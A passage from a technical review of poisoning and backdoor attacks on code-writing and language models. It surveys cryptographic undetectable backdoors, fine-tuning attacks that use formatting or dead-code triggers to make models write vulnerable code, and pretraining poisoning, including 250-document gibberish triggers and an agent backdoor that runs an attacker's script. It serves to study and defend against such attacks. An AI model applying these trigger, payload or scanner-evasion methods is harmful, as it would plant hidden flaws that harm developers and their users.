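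Fine-tuning 501 copies of one pretrained model would take less compute. The certificate would then cover only the fine-tuning data, because poison in the shared pretraining data could change all 501 votes at once.

Voting is also hard to apply to code. Hundreds of models asked for the same function may write it in hundreds of ways, leaving no version 500 votes ahead. The models could instead vote on each token, but the lead would have to exceed 500 every time, even for arbitrary choices such as a variable's name. Copying can also increase the number of poisoned examples, because if other programmers copy a poisoned file and make small edits, the hash function can send the copies to different slices, and each one counts separately.

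A much more efficient scheme than partitioning and voting may not exist. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this scheme comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible. A constant factor could still matter a great deal to someone paying to run 501 models.

### Backdoors planted by a dishonest trainer

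*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a model. In the paper's example, a bank orders a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing it, without the bank finding out.

Call the honest model f and the backdoored one f′. A test D may be any procedure that runs in a reasonable time and returns "clean" or "suspicious". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

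| Pr[ D(f) = suspicious ] − Pr[ D(f′) = suspicious ] |

is negligible. In the black-box version of this definition, D can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

The construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each loan application as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of the amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. To find an application on which f and f′ disagree, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof relies only on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

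An expert who inspected the weights might notice the signature checker but still couldn't produce a valid trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a white-box construction that even someone with all the weights and the training data couldn't detect. In it, the company trains the model properly but tampers with the random numbers the model starts from. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from ones that haven't been tampered with.

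The white-box proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to pretrained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has extended it to a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that, in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does. Other researchers have a white-box construction for language models, but it relies on a form of cryptographic obfuscation that Bogdanov and colleagues call "far from practical".

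These results matter most to people who download open-weight checkpoints, because whoever published the checkpoint controlled its training. Black-box tests can't prove that such a model is clean, no matter how many it passes. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a network that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. However, no programmer will type a valid signature by accident, so the attacker has to deliver the trigger, for example by leaving it in a file that a coding agent will read.

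### Backdoors planted through data alone

Someone who poisons a public repository can only supply examples, and can't insert a signature checker or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors made from examples alone would probably be detectable, because statistical methods had already found traces of them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attacks in which the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of the poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

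Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models and the defender's models then both scored about 50%, no better than chance, although the backdoored models had largely memorised their own training examples.

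In practice, the defender's difficulty is getting the labelled examples, because a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no collection of triggered inputs to learn from. Kaneko's proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not about noticing that a model has a backdoor, and it doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key. So the proof doesn't establish that poison in public code can evade every test, or that developers will find it.

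### Applying the proofs to coding models

The theory can't predict how many poisoned examples an attack on a real coding model would need. Manoj and Blum's formula depends on the VC dimension, which for neural networks grows with the number of weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the formula would give a figure in the billions or more, which is many millions of times the 250 documents that were enough in an experiment. The experiment doesn't contradict the formula, which gives a number that is sufficient in the worst case.

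Most of these proofs also concern classifiers, which have one correct label for each input, whereas a request for code has many acceptable answers. The proofs about learning usually assume that clean examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the model is trained in a single round. In practice, developers filter their data and train in several stages, and none of the theorems covers the whole sequence. Any of these steps could remove the poison or weaken the backdoor, but favouring well-connected projects could give a poisoned project more influence.

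Undetectability applies only to searching for a backdoor before anyone triggers it. A scanner or the harness may still catch the payload afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to neutralise backdoors without finding them. One method they analyse adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs. That can work for images, where small changes rarely matter, but changing a few random characters in a program will often break it.

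## Experiments that poison the fine-tuning data of code-writing models

Researchers poison models themselves to find out how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs and how reliably it works. They mostly poison the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning a small model takes little enough computation to repeat many times, changing one variable at a time. In one 2026 experiment, each run took about 14 minutes on a single graphics processor.

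### From weak encryption to disguised flaws

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) poisoned two code-completion models, GPT-2 and Pythia, so that they recommended weak encryption settings, including ECB, a mode that leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. The attack could also target only one chosen developer's files. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) criticise the basic version as conspicuous, because the backdoor activated whenever a program used an encryption library. Anyone who tested the model on encryption would have seen it.

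Two later attacks were designed to get past the people and tools that inspect code. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) hides the insecure code, or payload, in docstrings, the explanatory text that accompanies functions. It leaves out part of the payload, so the whole never appears in the training data, and the model learns to fill the gap with a word from the trigger. This works only if the trigger and the payload can share a word, which is why *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) left TrojanPuzzle out of its tests on one code weakness.

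*CodeBreaker* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the vulnerable code so that scanners no longer recognise it, although the flaw is still there. TrojanPuzzle mainly hides the poison from inspection before training, while CodeBreaker also hides the flaw from scans that a company might run on the finished model's code before using it.

Cotroneo and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, added increasing amounts of vulnerable code to the training data of several models. Fine-tuning on real vulnerable code doesn't always have much effect. Tran and colleagues scanned 6 million public scripts, collected those with flaws, and fine-tuned a model to reproduce the flawed functions. Its rate of improper input validation rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but its rate of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser,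 rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. The researchers attribute the weak effect to the poor quality and variety of the public examples, and for their own attack they had a model write better ones.

*Beware EviLLM* (2026) argues that poisoning is a clumsy method because developers can clean their data and the attacker can't change the payload after training. It proposes attacking through a compromised browser or account instead. The fixed payload is a limitation of every attack described here. But cleaning the data requires finding the poison, and a standard filter tried by Wang and colleagues missed all of it in two datasets, one with eight poisoned examples and one with 20.

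### A developer's formatting as the trigger

A backdoor is of little use if its trigger never appears in the victim's editor. Tran and colleagues point out that a completion tool's prompt consists mostly of code the developer has already written, so an outsider can't easily insert a trigger word into it. They instead used the formatting rules of Yapf as the trigger. Many Python programmers run an automatic formatter like Yapf to rearrange line breaks and indentation, so the victim's own software would insert the trigger.

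Their attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant, which makes this model poisoning in Fendley and colleagues' sense. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Its output normally hardly depends on how the input is formatted, so the first round of training used about 100,000 real scripts in five styles to teach it to distinguish them. The second round paired code in the Yapf style with vulnerable completions and other code with safe ones. For the weakness class CWE-20, improper input validation, this second dataset had 19,846 examples, half of them poisoned. In a typical flaw of this class, the program checks that a web address contains a trusted site's name, but not that the address belongs to that site.

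To test the model, the researchers removed a function from each of a set of real scripts and asked the model to write a replacement. They then used CodeQL, a program that analyses code without running it, to check whether the new function was vulnerable. The first three columns of figures come from scripts chosen because they involved the relevant kind of operation, and the last comes from 1,000 randomly chosen scripts.

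| Vulnerable output, by weakness class | Poisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, without trigger | Original model, same triggered scripts | Poisoned model, with trigger, random scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| Injected system commands (CWE-78) | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
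| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 83.2% |
| Injected database commands (CWE-89) | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

The CWE-20 test had 618 scripts. Without the trigger, the poisoned model wrote a vulnerable function for about 36 of them, compared with 21 for the original model. Those 15 extra flaws would be very hard to notice, because clean models make the same mistakes.

However, the scripts without the trigger were unformatted, so 5.8% isn't necessarily the rate for developers who use a different formatter. On random scripts that were unformatted or in the Yapf style, the original model produced no cross-site scripting, presumably because most of the missing functions had nothing to do with web pages. The poisoned model produced it 83% of the time. It probably often wrote web code where the program needed something else, and a programmer might well notice that.

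The poisoning also lowered the models' scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems. The abstract of *Poison with Style* puts the loss at under 5%, but the paper's results include larger drops. The model poisoned for CWE-20 fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. The model poisoned for database injection fell to 73.8% on HumanEval. Someone who compared the published checkpoint with the original could see a drop of that size, but couldn't tell from it that the cause was a backdoor.

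Another clue would be in the model's raw output, because the training examples teach it to begin each answer by stating whether the input is in the trigger style. The developer's tool is supposed to hide that statement and display only the code. If it doesn't, the statement would reveal the trigger to users.

The attack also worked on other models. On generated test scripts, the CWE-20 attack success rate was 94.9% for the main model, 95.4% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and 97.6% for a model with 7 billion weights. Telling the main model to write secure code did not change its rate.

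The first round of training, on formatting, helped the attack only a little for most weaknesses. When the main model skipped it and trained on the second dataset alone, its CWE-20 rate on real scripts was 87.7% instead of 90.9%, and its rate for cross-site scripting stayed at 95.2%. The attack failed when Tran and colleagues mixed the two datasets and trained the 7-billion-weight model on everything at once. The model wrote vulnerable code no more often than before, though about 8% of the mixture, nearly 10,000 examples, was poison for CWE-20. They suggest that the many clean examples drowned out the poison. But the trained model's scores were almost identical to the original's, with and without the trigger, so perhaps this training hardly changed the model. If their explanation is right, it is an important limit on the attack, because someone who only plants code in public repositories can't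 stop a developer from mixing it with clean code.

### How few examples are enough

An outsider is also unlikely to be able to supply even 0.1% of a training set. Wang and colleagues tested poisoning rates in that range on three models that summarise Java functions: CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART. They inserted a trigger, such as a line of code that can never run, into a few functions and replaced each function's description with the same reassuring sentence, which was the payload. A clean model would almost never write that sentence by chance, so its appearance clearly shows that the attack has worked.

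With a training set of 10,000 functions, three poisoned examples had no effect and nine raised the attack success rate above 80%, in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger. The false-trigger rate stayed under 0.1% in most tests at low poison rates. The researchers then fixed the number of poisoned examples at 20 and increased the amount of clean data. They chose 20 because half the repositories in their source contribute at least that many functions, so a single compromised repository could supply all the poisoned examples.

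With 20 poisoned functions among 300,000, the simplest trigger succeeded 82.9% of the time on CodeT5 and 61.1% on CodeT5+. On the full training set of 454,451, those rates fell to 2.2% and 2.9%, and the best result for any trigger was 14.1%. Twenty poisoned functions had no effect on PLBART, even among 100,000. According to the paper's abstract, 20 examples in 454,451 "successfully" implant a backdoor, but this is true only if any success rate above zero counts as success.

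Neither the poison rate nor the number of poisoned functions predicts success on its own. One poisoned function in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000, the same rate, produced working backdoors. Yet the same 20 functions nearly stopped working when the clean data grew by half. Adding enough clean data therefore protected these models, unlike in Manoj and Blum's simple setting, where the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

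The attack's success also depended on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate fell from over 80% with a batch size of one to under 5% with a batch size of 32. A poisoned example alone in its batch determines the whole adjustment, but in a larger batch its effect is averaged with those of clean examples. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of one for most of their other tests, which favoured the attacker.

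Larger batches also mean fewer adjustments in total, so some of the models may have learned less overall. PLBART's summary-quality score was 2.7 at a batch size of 32, compared with 18.3 for a clean model trained at a batch size of one. Batch size therefore probably affects the backdoor itself less than the headline figures suggest.

More passes through the data strengthened the backdoor at first and sometimes weakened it later. With five poisoned examples, CodeT5+ responded to the simplest trigger more than 90% of the time after four passes but only about 25% after ten. It had probably memorised the five functions whole and no longer recognised the trigger in new ones. Making the model's choice of words more random also reduced the success rate when the poison was very scarce, but made almost no difference at poison rates of 0.5% and above.

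An attacker can also choose which examples to poison. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) rank the candidates by how strongly the trigger, rather than the rest of the code, pushes a test model towards the payload. They tried this on CodeBERT, a model with 125 million weights, in three tasks: detecting defects, recognising functions that do the same thing, and repairing bugs. In defect detection, the payload is to call defective code safe.

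With a poison rate of 0.1%, or 21 examples, choosing the examples this way produced success rates of 70.7% and 73.9% for two triggers that insert a line of useless code. An unpoisoned model also classified the same triggered code as safe about 56% of the time, so the attack added only 14 and 18 percentage points. Choosing the examples at random added 4 and 2 points.

That is much less than the nine random examples achieved against the summarisers, although the poison rates were almost the same. The payload probably explains part of the difference. A model can easily learn to connect a trigger with a sentence that occurs nowhere else in the training data, but about half the examples in a defect-detection dataset are already labelled "safe". Batch size may explain some of the rest.

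In bug repair, the payload was a fixed patch containing an infinite loop, and the selected examples beat random ones in all 15 settings. In the main tests, the attacker could train the scoring model on the victim's own dataset, which an outsider couldn't normally do. When Lee and colleagues used a scoring model with a different architecture from the victim's, results fell by at most 3 percentage points.

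### Why some triggers leak

Wang and colleagues compared triggers that were identical in every poisoned example, triggers that followed a pattern, and triggers that a language model wrote afresh each time. For a given amount of poisoned data, triggers that varied more succeeded less often. Freshly written triggers also had the highest false-trigger rate, because more ordinary code happened to resemble them. Rare words worked better as triggers than common ones, and long triggers worked better than short ones. Triggers that are easy for the model to learn are often easy for a reviewer to see, so the attacker faces a trade-off.

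To avoid adding a useless line that could be removed, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, used unusual but legitimate programming habits as triggers, such as writing a loop in a less common form that does the same thing. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on four tasks: defect detection, clone detection, translation between programming languages, and bug repair. With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack's success rate was above 93% in every task. With 1% poisoned, it ranged from 70% for defect detection to 98% for repair, whereas an inserted line of dead code achieved at least 90% in every task, so the subtler trigger tended to need more poison. The model's ordinary performance changed by at most about one percentage point.

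A habit has to be fairly rare to work as a trigger. When 60% of the clean training examples already contained the pattern, the average success rate fell below 50%, because the pattern too often appeared without the payload. *Poison with Style* reports a similar result. With the popular formatter Black as the trigger for injected system commands, the model produced vulnerable code 84.6% of the time, but it still did so 48.4% of the time without the trigger. The rate without the trigger was 24.4% for the model that used the more distinctive Yapf and 18.1% for the original model.

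Ye and colleagues reject formatting triggers, arguing that automatic formatters would erase them. In *Poison with Style*, the formatter creates the trigger. Both can be right because they concern different stages. Reformatting all training code in one style would destroy a formatting trigger planted in public data, but it would not stop an attacker who trains the model and then waits for customers who format their code with Yapf.

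A 2026 experiment with adapters suggests that some models learn a much vaguer rule than the attacker intended. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that people can download and attach to an existing model to specialise it. In low-rank adaptation, the usual method, the original weights stay fixed and only the extra ones change during training. The experimenters trained 61 versions of CodeGen, a model with 350 million weights, on 17,715 Python functions. Some triggers were comments that looked like a programmer's notes, and others were changes to the code, such as a renamed variable or a check that always passes. The payload was a malicious line, such as one that opened a connection to an outside server.

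At a poison rate of 1%, or 177 functions, the comments had an average success rate of 82.8%. At 5%, the success rate rose to about 91%, and the model responded to each comment with its matching payload. The changes to the code worked only 31% of the time at 5% when one adapter was trained on five of them. Adapters trained on a single change succeeded 40 to 67% of the time.

Those single-trigger adapters also inserted payloads in response to changes they had not been trained on. One trained on a renamed variable did so in 42 to 50% of functions with a different change, and the one trained on the always-true check did so in 47 to 55%. The experimenters conclude that the adapters had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general. A simpler explanation for part of this may be that some adapters often inserted payloads whether or not the code had been changed. The adapter trained on all five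 changes did so in 17.5% of unchanged functions, compared with a false-trigger rate of 2% for comment triggers at the same poison rate.

A backdoor that reacts to unusual inputs in general would be easier to discover, because a defender might set it off with the wrong trigger. But ordinary programmers would also set it off more often, so the harm would spread beyond the attacker's intended victims.

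### Backdoors inherited from a pretrained model

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can poison the victim's fine-tuning dataset. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, calls this assumption "strong and often unrealistic". The attacker it studies instead publishes a poisoned code encoder, a model that turns code into a list of numbers representing the code's meaning. Developers fine-tune encoders for tasks such as finding defects, and those who use the poisoned one end up with a backdoored model even if their fine-tuning data is clean.

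Across three encoders and three tasks, the average attack success rate was 91.62%, and ordinary performance fell by 1.26%. Checking the fine-tuning data for poison can't prevent this attack because the data contains none.

Encoders are a modest part of modern coding tools, but some evidence suggests that code-writing models behave similarly. Tran and colleagues further trained their poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 secure scripts. This didn't affect the CWE-20 backdoor, but it weakened the one for database injection from 72.4% to 60.2%. Both experiments suggest that a company building on someone else's checkpoint can't rely on training with its own clean data to remove the checkpoint's backdoors.

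### How far the results carry

Across the studies, fine-tuning could install a backdoor in every kind of code model tested, from 125 million weights to 70 billion, and distinctive triggers worked better than common ones. Ordinary performance usually fell too little to reveal the attack, although *Poison with Style* is a partial exception. The number of poisoned examples needed is much less settled, since it varied with the task, the trigger and how the victim trained the model.

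Experiments with fewer poisoned examples also tend to use smaller models. Those with only a handful used payloads such as a fixed sentence or a yes-or-no label, and small models such as CodeBERT, which has about one eight-thousandth as many weights as Kimi K2.5. The experiments that made models with tens of billions of weights write vulnerable code used thousands of poisoned examples, which made up half the dataset. None of these experiments shows that one compromised repository could make a large, modern model write exploitable code, but they don't rule it out. Larger models were no more resistant when the attacker controlled the training.

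Another limit is that Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues put the poison directly into the training set, although they all describe an attacker who can only contribute data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that planting poison through public repositories takes considerable resources and may fail. They also think few developers would use a poisoned dataset from an unknown publisher.

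The success rates also include model output that a programmer might reject. This matters more for a function, which a colleague will review and test, than for a summary or a defect label, which people may believe without checking.

Finally, vulnerable code is harder to count than a fixed sentence. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to grade the trained model. If CodeQL wrongly flags a harmless pattern, the model learns to write that pattern and each instance counts as a successful attack. A second scanner, Meta's CodeShield, caught about 74% of the injected system commands but none of the flaws in three other classes, including CWE-20. Tran and colleagues take these misses as a sign that the attack is stealthy, but CodeShield also missed every flaw of those three classes in the code written without the trigger, so it may be unable to recognise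 them. Security experts could find out how many of the flagged functions are dangerous by checking a sample by hand or trying to exploit the code.

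## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Outsiders can reach pretraining data more easily than any other part of a model's training, but experiments on it require the most computation because testing a different amount of poison means training another model from scratch. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model with 4 billion weights on 16 high-end graphics processors for four and a half days. This took about 1,700 processor-hours, compared with 14 minutes for a small fine-tuning run.

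The few researchers who pretrained models on poisoned data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Experiments since 2025 have greatly lowered the estimate of how much data an attacker must poison for the simplest payload, but not for every payload.

### The first estimate

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last after a model is trained into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained the models as chatbots on clean data, first on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones.

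"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" reports tests of four payloads. In the first, a trigger made the model reply in gibberish, and some of the finished models did so for every prompt containing the trigger. In the second, the trigger made the model repeat its whole prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. The third was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, but this didn't survive safety training, although the trigger still often made the model incoherent. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product or factual claim over another for all users. Like the effects of the first two payloads, this preference survived safety training.

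Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poison for the gibberish attack, which still clearly worked at a rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

For a developer with 11 trillion training tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% means 11 billion poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues thought this rate was attainable. Earlier researchers had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in time for the changes to appear in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset in this experiment, so those changes would poison a little under 0.3% of it. However, every model was trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attack depended on the proportion of poisoned data or the absolute amount.

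### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random starting points for each, for a total of 72 models.

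Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 100 means that each token had roughly a one-in-100 chance of coming next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

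Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran a study with two British institutes that tested poisoned documents on models of four sizes. The attack failed on all four with 100 documents but worked on all four with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic's account, the smallest model responded latest and least to 250 documents, while with 500 the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

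The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison rate was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion weights × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about 22 times the rate for the largest model, yet the attack worked no better. Poisoning the largest model at Zhang and colleagues' main rate of 0.1% would have taken 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many. Their lowest successful rate for gibberish, 0.001%, would have taken only about six times as many. The more important change is that the number of poisoned tokens needed no longer grows with the training set.

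The backdoors appeared quite suddenly. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just short of the threshold. The smallest model needed 150 to 250.

### Switching languages

Gibberish is an easy payload because almost any disruption of the model's output counts as success. Anthropic says the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Researchers can usually measure vulnerable code reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

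Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German while remaining coherent. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. When they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Timing hardly mattered either, since the same number of examples worked on checkpoints from a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining.

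The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate weight updates, so examples in the same batch are partly wasted.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time. A formula they fitted to these results is

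attack success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The size of the dataset has a much weaker effect. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. In another test, they trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and the poison count again mattered far more than the rate.

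The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Depending on this setting, attacking GPT-3.5 took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples. The "near-constant" number in the paper's title therefore holds only for a given training setup, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

### What later training removes

Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened Pythia's language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but the researchers had too few cases to explain the differences. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

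Souly and colleagues also tried to imitate safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 examples reduced its success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. The test favors the defender, though, because the training targets the payload directly, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't design such training.

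The study didn't test whether the 250-document gibberish backdoor survives the full process of making a chatbot, or whether the attack works for backdooring code. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same dynamics hold for code, and notes that earlier work found backdooring code harder than causing gibberish.

### Planting a command

Hu and colleagues studied the effect of later training on a more dangerous payload. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands, through training on example tasks, safety preferences and reinforcement learning. The poison taught the models to write a command that downloads a script from an attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, which answers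 the objection in *Beware EviLLM* that a poisoner can't change the payload after training.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a software change, as if the command were the normal procedure. A language model wrote both kinds, covering many topics and styles. The attacker didn't know the finished agent's conversation format, so the imitated dialogues used other formats.

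The researchers also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an Anthropic employee might type without the attacker doing anything.

The table gives results for models of the largest size after all later training, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is an average over three models. In the first column of results, a prompt counts as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

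| Form of poison and trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule, ordinary path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Stated rule, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Imitated dialogue, ordinary path | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Imitated dialogue, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The per-attempt figure is closer to the risk a user runs on a single request. The per-prompt figure matters more to an attacker who needs only one success among many users. For rare strings, if every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, roughly 40% of prompts would have produced at least one success. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of tasks.

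Clean training didn't remove the stronger backdoor. With stated rules and ordinary paths, the rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after the example tasks, 91.3% after the safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Teaching the model to act as an agent raised the rate, which was only 30.2% straight after pretraining, probably because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format.

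Hu and colleagues think a stated rule works better because the model learns it as a fact about the world, while later training on conversations easily overwrites an imitated reply. They didn't test this explanation, and the stated rules were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the dialogues. Either way, a defender's filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the more effective poison.

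### Checks on the agent experiment

Models pretrained without poison never produced the attacker's command, which confirms that it came from the poison, though a clean model could hardly have guessed the attacker's address anyway. Controls on the poisoned models are more informative about the trigger. These models produced the command on none of 300 ordinary terminal requests, and in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. They scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

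The ordinary-path trigger also worked with paths absent from the poisoned data. After the first stage of later training, it worked on the largest models for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of those with familiar ones, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than just memorizing specific paths.

The gap between ordinary paths and rare strings is harder to interpret because the tasks also differed. The rare string appeared in routine jobs such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything from those jobs. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up systems, and the example request in the paper explicitly asks for a remote setup script. An agent is more likely to download and run a script when the task calls for it. Hu and colleagues don't report testing the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so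 the false-trigger rate in that case is unknown.

The researchers searched the agent's output for the command but did not run it. A second model classified 98.5% of the ordinary-path commands it examined, and 93.7% of the rare-string ones, as commands that would work if pasted into a terminal. Some harnesses would require the user's permission before running a command. The agents were also weak by current standards. The largest ones gave exactly the expected command on about 11.5% of ordinary requests.

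### Comparing the doses

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the agent experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each lower rate, so those results are noisier.

| | Gibberish | Attacker's command |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (weights) | 13 billion | 4 billion |
| Training data | 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
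| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | about 500,000 |
| Poison rate | 0.00016% | 0.0005% |
| Result | Reliable gibberish after the trigger | Command on 1.4% of prompts in at least one of 32 attempts |

Getting a model to produce the command took far more poison than getting it to produce gibberish. With ten times as many documents, slightly more tokens and about three times the poison rate, the attack succeeded on only 14 of 1,000 prompts and in 0.07% of attempts. Hu and colleagues tested five models with 250 documents, including a 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary-path trigger, and none ever produced the command. Their documents were shorter, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens.

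Besides the payload, clean training could help explain the difference. Hu and colleagues measured the command after a long course of clean training, which Souly and colleagues' gibberish models didn't go through. But the payload probably accounts for much of the difference, because a gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted with 1 million poisoned tokens survived clean chatbot training. That dose is only twice the one that barely worked for the command. An exact web address is harder to learn than a tendency to write nonsense, and the agent has to produce it inside a working command.

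The 1.4% result also came from the weaker trigger. Hu and colleagues didn't try 2,500 documents with ordinary paths on the largest model. That combination might have worked better, though it produced nothing on the two smaller models by the end of training. Their payload is a fixed string. A coding agent would need to learn something more flexible to add a subtle flaw suited to each project, and the paper doesn't settle whether poisoning can teach that.

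### Poison rate or poison count

Part of the disagreement over whether rate or count matters comes from measuring different kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison damages a model's ordinary predictions, without any backdoor. They found that the damage follows an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

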